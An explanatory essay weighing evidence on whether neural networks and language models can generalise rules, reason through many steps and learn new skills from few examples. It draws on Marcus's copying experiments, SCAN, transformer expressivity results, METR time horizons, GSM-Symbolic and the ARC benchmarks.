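After Marcus taught a network to copy all the numbers, odd and even, and then to reverse the even ones, it still could not reverse odd ones. People, by contrast, can immediately turn S O C into C O S after seeing that W X H becomes H X W. Marcus also trained a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a trace of what came before, on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". It could not complete "a blicket is a …". He argued that training it on such sentences for 999 words would not enable it to complete one for the thousandth.

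Marcus considered several solutions. One small network could copy the digits one at a time, using the same weight for each, or a single unit could represent the whole number by its level of activity. If the weight from that unit to the output is 1, the network copies 7 as easily as 6. Marcus agreed that both would work, but he counted them as symbolic programs built from network parts, because they apply one operation to whatever is in a slot. He called such a slot a variable, and concluded that a system can extend rules to arbitrary new cases only if it has machinery for variables from the start. He developed this into a theory of the mind in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*.

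His definition of a symbolic program was broad enough to include image networks that use the same weights at every position in a picture. Such networks had existed since the 1980s, and few people would call them symbolic. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether to call a network symbolic if it succeeded.

### Rule learning in infants

In 1999, Marcus and three colleagues reported in *Science* that seven-month-old infants could recognise a pattern in syllables they had not heard before, which his networks could not do. Each infant listened for two minutes to three-syllable sentences with one pattern, either ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). The researchers then played sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and timed how long the infant looked towards the source of each one. In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants looked longer when the pattern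 was new to them. Since the syllables were also new, the infants could not have relied on which sounds usually follow each other.

Connectionists soon built networks that could tell the patterns apart. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman first trained a recurrent network to report whether each syllable in a long stream was the same as the one before. The network then learned the infants' patterns and recognised them in new syllables. Marcus objected that the training signal, "same" or "different", already supplied the rule. Other researchers described syllables by continuous features of their sound, so that a new syllable fell among the familiar ones. This makes the problem easier because the input is no longer completely new, but infants' hearing may do something similar.

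The infants' ability is also less general than the first results suggested. In 2019, Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues combined the results of 63 experiments on 1,318 infants and found that infants were most likely to learn such patterns from stimuli that were meaningful to them, such as speech. This would be odd if the infants were applying a rule to variables regardless of their content.

### SCAN

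In 2017, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether much larger recurrent networks, of the kind then used for translation, could learn and apply general rules. Their test, SCAN, consists of about 20,000 commands in simplified English, each of which the network has to convert into a series of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes "turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk". A few rules generate all the commands, so anyone who knows the rules can carry out all of them.

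The scores depended on how Lake and Baroni divided the commands between training and testing:

| Training commands | Test commands | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80 percent | The other 20 percent | 99.8% |
| All that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" by itself, and all commands without it | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| "Jump" by itself, and all commands without it | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

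The networks were trained on "walk twice", "run twice" and "jump", but they could not carry out "jump twice". They did much better with "turn left" because turning left also occurs in commands such as "walk left". Marcus's analysis fits this difference well. In training, the action "jump" was correct only as the whole answer to a one-word command, so training on any longer command lowered the networks' output for it.

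The same networks learned nearly all of SCAN's rules from a random sample, so they did not fail because the rules were hard to represent. But it was unclear whether the networks or the training examples were at fault. The training set contained only a few verbs, and nothing in it showed that a verb learned by itself could be combined with "twice". In 2022, Arkil Patel and colleagues added many more verbs to the training commands, and ordinary networks then handled "jump" almost perfectly. More examples of the same kind could not have helped Marcus's copying networks in this way.

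### The 2023 meta-learning network

Lake and Baroni took the idea of changing the examples much further in a paper in *Nature* in 2023. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on about 100,000 small artificial languages. Each training episode worked like this:

1. The computer invented a language with its own words and rules.
2. The network received a few example sentences with their meanings, followed by a new sentence.
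3. It had to produce the new sentence's meaning, and training adjusted its weights to reduce the error.

Words changed meaning from one episode to the next, so memorising their meanings was useless. The network could do well only by learning to work out a rule from examples and apply it to new words. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

Lake and Baroni compared the network with 25 people who learned a similar language, in which "dax" might stand for a red circle and another word might mean that whatever came before it should appear three times. After 14 examples, people answered correctly about 81 percent of the time. Their mistakes followed patterns, such as translating each word into exactly one symbol. The network scored about 82 percent and made similar mistakes. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 got at most 58 percent right.

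The similarity to people is less impressive because Lake and Baroni deliberately put human-like errors into the training episodes. The network's ability to infer rules matters more. In a version of the experiment based on SCAN, it made errors on fewer than 1 percent of the "jump" commands. But it failed on every command that required a longer series of actions than any in its training, and on every English sentence with an unfamiliar, more complex structure. It had learned to use new words in familiar kinds of sentence, which is what it was trained to do.

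The experiment gives a possible explanation of why development should produce a systematic mind, a question Chalmers had left open. Children constantly meet new words and have to use them in new sentences, so practice might make their thinking systematic without built-in symbols. But the network practised on 100,000 artificial languages, which no child does, and the experiment doesn't show that ordinary childhood provides enough of the right practice.

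### Language models and variables

Ordinary text gives a language model a lot of incidental practice of this kind. Stories introduce names that the model has never seen and use them again, and computer programs often define new variables. A new word such as "blicket" is also less of a problem than it was in 1998, because software splits it into familiar tokens. Marcus argued that describing items by shared features could not solve the problem in general, because some new items would have new features. This approach largely works for written words, because every word consists of characters that the model has seen.

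A transformer can also copy a token without learning a separate rule for that token. Its attention operation compares the current position in the text with earlier ones and brings forward information from those that match. It uses the same weights at every position. After "a rose is a rose, a blicket is a", attention can find "blicket" by its place in the pattern and pass it on to the output.

In 2025, Yukang Yang and colleagues found evidence that trained models do something close to this. They gave open language models the infants' ABA and ABB patterns, filled with arbitrary tokens, and found parts of the models that work in three stages. Early layers represent each token by its relation to the others, so the first and third tokens of an ABA pattern get the same label. Middle layers continue the pattern of labels, and later layers look up which token the predicted label stands for. When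 the researchers disabled these parts, the models became much worse at the task.

Yiwei Wu and colleagues, also in 2025, trained a transformer from scratch to give the value of one variable in short programs with chains of assignments, such as *a* = 5, *b* = *a*, *c* = *b*. At first the network guessed among the numbers in the program. Later it relied on shortcuts that favoured the earliest assignments, and finally it learned to follow the chain. Because the network had no built-in place to store each variable, this is good evidence that training can produce a way of handling variables, at least when the training programs require one.

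Language models can solve SCAN easily with the right help. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues had a version of GPT-3 first break a command into smaller ones and then translate these in turn. Given 14 examples, it scored at least 99 percent on every split of the data, including the one that tested longer commands. With ordinary written-out reasoning it scored only 16 percent. However, the researchers had worked out how to divide the problem. The model may also have seen parts of SCAN in training, since the dataset had been public for years.

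These models still show two of the failures Marcus described. Some tokens, such as those made from the names of prolific internet users, hardly ever occur in training. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that GPT models could not repeat such tokens when asked, and sometimes produced an unrelated word instead. This closely resembles the copying experiment, with a rare token in place of the final 1.

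The other failure resembles an example from Marcus's 1998 paper. A person who learns that the sibling of Cain is Abel immediately knows that the sibling of Abel is Cain, but a network that has to learn each answer separately does not. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues further trained language models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as that a certain fictitious person is the composer of a certain piece. When asked who composed the piece, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. However, the same kind of model can usually answer in both directions if the fact is in its prompt.

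In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues directly compared learning from input with learning from further training. With some exceptions, models were better at reversing statements and making simple deductions when the information was in their input than when they had been trained on it. The gap shrank when the training data also included inferences that a model had drawn from its input. A transformer can therefore apply a rule to information in its input while still storing what it learns in training as largely separate facts.

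### How much of the 1998 claim survives

Marcus's claim is correct for the networks he tested. He derived it from the training formula, so neither faster computers nor training on more even numbers would change the result. He said explicitly that it covered feedforward and simple recurrent networks and might not apply to others. Anyone who cites the paper as proof that neural networks in general cannot learn rules claims more than Marcus did.

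Later work has most changed researchers' views on the importance of training data. Florian Redhardt and colleagues found in 2025 that standard networks learned to combine the parts of a task in new ways as they got larger and had more data, provided the training examples covered enough of the possible tasks. That condition explains much of how networks have performed on SCAN. Varied examples can teach a suitable network that a rule is general, but the network may learn to generalize only in the ways the examples show.

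Marcus's broader claim, that general rules require built-in machinery for variables, is harder to judge. Attention was designed by people, not learned in training, and it moves information from one place to another regardless of its content, much like the copy instruction he described. He could fairly argue that transformers succeed because they contain part of the machinery he asked for. But attention doesn't specify which things are variables or what the rules are, and the models that Yang and Wu examined learned both through much the same kind of small weight changes that failed in 1998.

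Systematicity is therefore a poor basis for claiming that no extension of current methods can reach human-level AI. The evidence better supports the claim that networks are unreliable, because the rules they learn hold for the lengths and structures they were trained on but may fail beyond them. By contrast, a person who understands "jump twice" can also carry out a command that requires 48 actions, given enough patience and perhaps written notes.

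## Whether language models can reason through many steps

Language models, too, do much better when they write out their steps, and part of the reason is mathematical.

### The limit on a model that answers at once

A ball is hidden under one of five cups in a row. Someone reads out a list of swaps, such as "swap the second cup with the fifth", and asks where the ball ends up. The obvious method is to update the ball's position after every swap, so a list of 1,000 swaps takes 1,000 updates, each of which depends on the one before.

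A transformer that has to answer immediately can't work this way. It passes every token through the same stack of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. A longer list of swaps gives each layer more tokens to process but doesn't add layers, so the network can't do more steps in sequence.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarises the formal result that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no written steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length, if its number of components grows no faster than some power of the length. Following the cups is probably outside this class, and so is deciding whether a map of one-way streets contains a route between two places. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller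 than the classes these problems belong to, though most experts believe it is. If they are right, no amount of training could make such a transformer solve either problem for inputs of every length, because no setting of its weights would work.

The incapacity claim depends on a lasting obstacle of this kind, but the result concerns lists of unlimited length. A network could also merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers whose number of layers grows this slowly can also solve the street-map problem, whereas making the layers wider would probably take an impractical number of units. A network with many layers might therefore handle any list of swaps that people would actually give it.

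The result also applies only to a model that writes nothing down. If a model writes the ball's position after every swap, it only ever has to look up the last position and apply one more swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) puts the gain simply: the number of layers limits how many operations a transformer can do in sequence, but writing *T* intermediate tokens raises that limit to *T*. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what different amounts of writing make possible:

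| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more, but probably still not the street map |
| About *n* | Anything that means updating one of a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| Up to some power of *n* | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is some power of *n* |

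A transformer that can write an unlimited number of tokens can imitate any computer program. Proofs of this typically have the transformer use those tokens to keep track of the program's state and memory, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them. They also concern idealised transformers, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that the longest computations would probably take too much computation to be practical. Still, experiments also suggest that writing out intermediate steps helps. In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained a model with 6 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. It solved 20.6 percent when it wrote out its working and 5.2 percent when it answered directly, according to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026).

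The limit on sequential computation is therefore a good argument against models that answer immediately, but not against reasoning models, which can write as many steps as they need if they can get the steps right.

### LeCun's argument that errors compound

Yann LeCun has argued that long outputs are exactly where language models must fail. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, a chain of *n* steps is entirely correct with probability

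(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each step has a 1 percent chance of error, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) quotes LeCun and others as calling language models "exponentially diverging diffusion processes".

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong and that mistakes are never corrected. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the first assumption, because most tokens in a text follow easily from what came before, and errors cluster at a few key tokens. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 10 key tokens, each with a 1 percent chance of error, and each of the others has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The text will then be correct about 90 percent of the time.

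Checking makes an even larger difference. If a checker catches nine errors in ten and the model redoes those steps, the error rate falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent, and all 100 steps succeed about 90 percent of the time. If the model instead makes three independent attempts at each step and takes the majority answer, a step fails only when at least two attempts are wrong, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. All 100 steps then succeed 97 percent of the time.

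Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a version of LeCun's claim in which the chance of success falls at least exponentially with the length of the output. But the proof assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, which is the point in dispute. Majumdar also shows that a checker that resets errors slows the decline. Such a checker is realistic for code, where most faults appear near where they occur, but not for a poem, whose quality depends on the whole.

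LeCun's worry has some experimental support, because one mistake can make later mistakes more likely. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers being multiplied, yet *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* found that models predicted it better after correct earlier digits than after digits they had generated themselves. The paper suggests that a model may keep making mistakes after its own faulty output. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the later error rate of models that did not write out their reasoning. Qwen3, which did write out its reasoning, stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn.

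Next-token prediction also doesn't make this snowballing inevitable. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), training can avoid it entirely if the network can represent the true probabilities. If the network can't, avoiding it is still possible in principle, but there is a limit to how much efficient algorithms can reduce it.

### What METR's data show about long tasks

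METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has collected the best-known data on how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. Its current test has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of the tasks, METR paid skilled people to do them and timed the work. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate against the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone.

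Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of these curves. It amounts to LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every such minute, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

where *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Setting *S* to 0.8 gives *t* = *T*₅₀ · ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, so the 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon. METR publishes both, which makes this easy to check:

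| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 10 min | 19 min | 0.17 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 24 min | 39 min | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 1 h 9 min | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 1 h 43 min | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 1 h 53 min | 0.26 |
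| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5 h 9 min | at most 0.19 |

Every ratio is below 0.322. On tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, the agents do worse than they would with a constant failure rate, and on longer tasks they do better.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026 because of an analysis by Hamilton (2026), who fitted a more flexible curve, *S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ). Here *s* sets the overall length and *k* sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports *k* values of about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. A *k* of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15, close to most of the ratios in the table. It also implies a 6 percent success rate on a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, whereas a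 constant failure rate implies 0.1 percent.

But the same curve can arise even if errors compound at a constant rate within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for their length, and an agent's success rate on them halves with every 30 minutes of human time. The other half are easy, and its success rate on them halves every 8 hours. Across all the tasks, the agent's 50% horizon is 90 minutes and its 80% horizon is 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The agent does better on long tasks than its results on short ones would suggest only because it still succeeds at the easy ones.

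METR's data show such differences between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have ended the same way only 3 percent of the time. The particular task, rather than bad luck at some step, therefore determines much of the outcome.

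In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) used these repeated attempts to separate the two explanations. The more often attempts at the same task have the same outcome, the more of the curve's shape comes from differences between tasks. The data did not show the failure rate falling during a task for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the rate seemed to rise, as it would if mistakes led to more mistakes. This apparent rise depends on assumptions the data cannot confirm, and in the newer data it disappears if one counts only tasks with measured human times. It may also mean only that longer tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest.

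### How far to trust the time horizons

The ratios are uncertain. METR calls measurements above 16 hours "unreliable" with its current tasks, including the one for Claude Mythos Preview. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the others. The 95 percent range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to over 12 hours. That estimate and others in the table predate a correction in March 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

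The horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR's researchers usually fit a logistic curve, which assigns almost no probability to failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures distort the whole fit. In March, METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its results had only improved, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. This change alone would raise the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from 0.10 to more than 0.2.

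A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The overall increase is far larger than these uncertainties. GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6's in February 2026 was about 180 times as long. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth up to then mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. Earlier models tended to repeat actions that had already failed.

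Even if LeCun's formula is correct, it does not rule out such growth. If the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.01%, the length of a chain that succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to about 6,900. Compounding errors therefore set no fixed limit on what language models can do, and the argument does not show that they are incapable of reasoning through many steps.

The argument is much stronger as a warning about reliability, because many jobs need a success rate of 99%, not 50%. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate would put the 99% horizon at about 10 minutes, and Hamilton's curve with *k* = 0.6 would put it at less than 40 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

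### GSM-Symbolic and altered problems

Another objection is that language models only match each problem to similar ones in their training data, and don't reason at all. If so, small changes to a familiar problem should make them much less accurate.

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this with GSM-Symbolic. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates and made 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same method of solution. Most of the models they tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. But the best models' scores barely changed. GPT-4o, for example, scored about 95 percent on both.

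A second test added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63 percent on such questions, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from about 95 percent to 77. The largest drop for any model was about 65 points.

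Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 that many of the drops in the first test were no larger than chance would produce. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder. These objections don't apply to the kiwi questions, where the drops were far too big to be explained by chance or harder arithmetic. However, Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give the questions to people, and a schoolchild who has learned that every number in a word problem matters might subtract the kiwis too.

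In 2025, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues designed a harder test by slightly changing 279 difficult competition problems so that the original method no longer worked. Accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for the reasoning model o1-mini and about 13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and the models sometimes applied the old method anyway. Some of the drop may be because the altered problems were harder. Even so, the results are good evidence that these models relied too much on familiar solutions, though not that they did nothing else, since they solved most of the altered problems. All the models in these tests are much weaker than those of 2026.

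### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step without changing the rules. A program checked every move. They compared reasoning models with similar models that did not write out their reasoning, for example Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off.

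One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To do this, the player moves the top *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the *n* − 1 disks on top of it. The number of moves is therefore *M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, or 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

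On the easiest puzzles, the plain models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On somewhat harder ones, the reasoning models were ahead, and beyond a certain difficulty both kinds scored zero. Near that difficulty, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had much of their 64,000-token allowance left. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt barely helped.

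Within days, Alex Lawsen objected that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer, because the models had to list every move. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks takes roughly 330,000 tokens, five times the token limit. Lawsen also noted that models sometimes stopped listing moves and wrote that the pattern continued, and that they could write a correct program for 15 disks when asked for one.

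The limit on output can explain the failures from 12 or 13 disks upwards, but not those at ten disks, where a solution takes only about 10,000 tokens. Compounding errors are a better explanation for those. A model that gets 99 percent of moves right, and never checks them, will solve the puzzle 73 percent of the time with five disks, 28 percent of the time with seven and about once in 29,000 attempts with ten. The score can collapse for the same reason that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Marcus counted the programs as another success for hybrid systems.

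Lawsen's other main objection was to the scoring of a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the researchers had counted the models' answers as failures. That was a clear mistake, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, while it almost always solved a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. Neither compounding errors nor the output limit can explain this difference, which is the best evidence Shojaee and colleagues have for pattern matching. They suggested that the larger river puzzles are rare on the internet, so the models had seen few examples.

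Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. They gave each move to a fresh copy of the model, with only the current position and a rule for choosing the next move, and chose the answer by a vote among several attempts. The result shows that checking each move can completely stop errors from compounding. It is much weaker evidence that models can plan, because people had divided up the task and supplied the rule.

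### New mathematics problems

If models can only match problems to ones they have seen, they should do worst on difficult, unpublished problems. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, consists largely of such problems, which mathematicians wrote for the test with answers that a computer can check. The hardest group, Tier 4, is meant to challenge specialists for weeks.

When FrontierMath's Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, an article by the Chinese technology site QbitAI. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected many faulty problems and reduced the set to 43. OpenAI also paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so its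 models' scores are less convincing than an outsider's would be. A correct final answer also doesn't prove that every step towards it was sound. But none of this could plausibly account for most of the rise.

These scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that models only look up near-copies of old problems. A critic can still say that models recombine known methods, which is also a kind of pattern matching, and this is probably true of much of what they do. Mathematicians also do much of their work this way, so it would keep a machine from human-level performance only if some necessary task required more.

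Open problems are a better source of such tasks, because nobody knows in advance which methods will work. Epoch AI reported in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) that models succeed far less often on these problems. But mathematicians have so far failed to solve them too, so a low success rate would count against the models only if people with the same time and resources did better.

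## Learning something new from few examples

The models that solved FrontierMath's problems had trained on far more mathematics than anyone could read in a lifetime. Their scores show great skill, but they don't show how well the models would do at something they had hardly practised. François Chollet has argued since 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills from little practice, and he has designed a series of tests to measure that ability.

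### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a given task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying more training data. If a person plays chess well, it is safe to infer that she is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. The inference fails for a chess program, whose skill may owe everything to the intelligence of its builders. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill:

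*I* = average over tasks of [*ω* · *θ* · Σ *p* · *G* / (*P* + *E*)]

- *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω* is the weight given to the task's importance.
- The sum runs over every course of training that gets the system to that level, and *p* is the probability of each course.
- *G*, the generalisation difficulty, is how far the solution differs from what the training examples and the system's starting knowledge already supply.
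- *P*, the priors, is how much of the solution the system had before training.
- *E*, the experience, is how much relevant information that was new to it the system received during training.

Chollet measures the last three by the length of computer programs. If the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, and the system's starting knowledge leaves only 800 bits to be found, *P* is 0.2. Suppose two systems have this *P* on a task where *G* is 0.4. One needs an *E* of 0.3, and the other needs 1.8 because it has to see the same information repeatedly. Leaving aside the weights, they score 0.4/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8 and 0.4/(0.2 + 1.8) = 0.2. A program whose builders put in the finished solution has a *G* of almost 0, so it scores almost 0 however well it performs.

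*G* depends on how poorly the simplest rule that fits past examples handles new ones. In one of Chollet's examples, −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails if −0.1 is also true, but a longer program that stores the first two numbers and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

Nobody can calculate *I* for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that performs a given task. The formula is mainly a guide to designing tests, and Chollet did not claim it was the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word.

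A machine that could not learn on the job would fall short of a human worker, because jobs change and every workplace has customers, tools and habits that appear in no training data. The first premise of the incapacity argument is therefore fairly secure here. Human-level AI, as defined earlier, requires only performance, so a machine that already had every skill would meet the standard without learning anything, but it would have to know these changes and local details in advance.

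### An ARC puzzle

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs, and the test-taker has to produce the output for a new input. Here is a shortened version of a puzzle from *Impact of Noise on LLM-Models Performance in Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC)* (2025), with 0 for black, 2 for red and 8 for cyan:

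| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 8 0 0 0 8 0 0 | 0 8 2 2 2 8 0 0 |
| Example 2 | 8 0 0 8 0 0 0 0 | 8 2 2 8 0 0 0 0 |
| Test | 0 0 8 0 0 0 0 8 | ? |

The first example fits several rules, such as "colour the third, fourth and fifth cells red" and "put three red cells after the first cyan one". The second example rules out both, but not "fill the gap between the cyan cells with red", so the answer is 0 0 8 2 2 2 2 8. The examples also fit the rule "fill gaps of two or three cells and leave longer ones alone", but people hardly ever consider rules like this, just as the adults in Marcus's copying experiment did not consider changing the final 1 to a 0.

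Real ARC puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and up to ten colours. The original collection had 400 training puzzles and 600 for evaluation, 200 of which Chollet kept private. To make the test fair to people and machines, he assumed only that solvers have what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic expectations about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people seem to be born with. The puzzles contain no words, and no two have the same rule, so memorising old answers should not help.

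In 2019, Chollet thought that no existing machine-learning technique could make progress on ARC. He suggested writing a small programming language of grid operations, generating programs in it, and keeping those that reproduced the examples. The winner of a 2020 competition did roughly this by brute force and solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles.

### How models caught up on the first two versions

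The later history comes mostly from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best competition entry in 2024 scored 53.5 percent using test-time training. This method makes many variants of a puzzle's examples, for instance by rotating or recolouring them, and briefly trains a network on them before the network answers. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with about 170 times as much computing power.

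*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) shows how much of the improvement can come from practice on the kind of problem in the test. The language model Mistral Large 2 solved 2.5 percent of a set of ARC puzzles with one attempt per puzzle, and 26 percent with 6,000 attempts per puzzle, including revisions of earlier ones. After researchers trained it on programs from its own searches, it solved 45.5 percent with the same number of attempts. Even wrong programs were useful for training, because each one is a correct solution to a different puzzle, the one whose outputs it produces. People solve most ARC puzzles with far fewer than 6,000 attempts.

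ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same format but harder puzzles, which combine several rules or apply one rule after another. They take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the original puzzles. GPT-4.5 and Llama 4, large models that did not write out their reasoning, scored 0 percent, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that o3 scored 3.0 percent, while the average person scored 60. By July 2026, ARC Prize's results table showed 92.5 percent for GPT-5.6 and 90.4 for Claude Opus 5.

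### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has at most seven kinds of action. The player isn't told what the actions do or how to win, and has to find out by experimenting. The later levels of each game build on what the player learned in the earlier ones.

The score measures how quickly a system learns. If a typical successful human player needs *h* actions to complete a level on first meeting it and the AI needs *a*, the AI gets

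*S* = (*h*/*a*)²

with a cap slightly above 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so an AI that completes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions gets (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10 percent. A low score can therefore hide a good deal of success.

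The statement that people can solve all of the games means that each game can be completed by some people, but the average person would not complete all of them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them completed every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

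| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Infer one rule from a few grids | Infer and combine several rules | Learn a game without instructions |
| People | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | Average 60% | Every game solved by at least two of ten |
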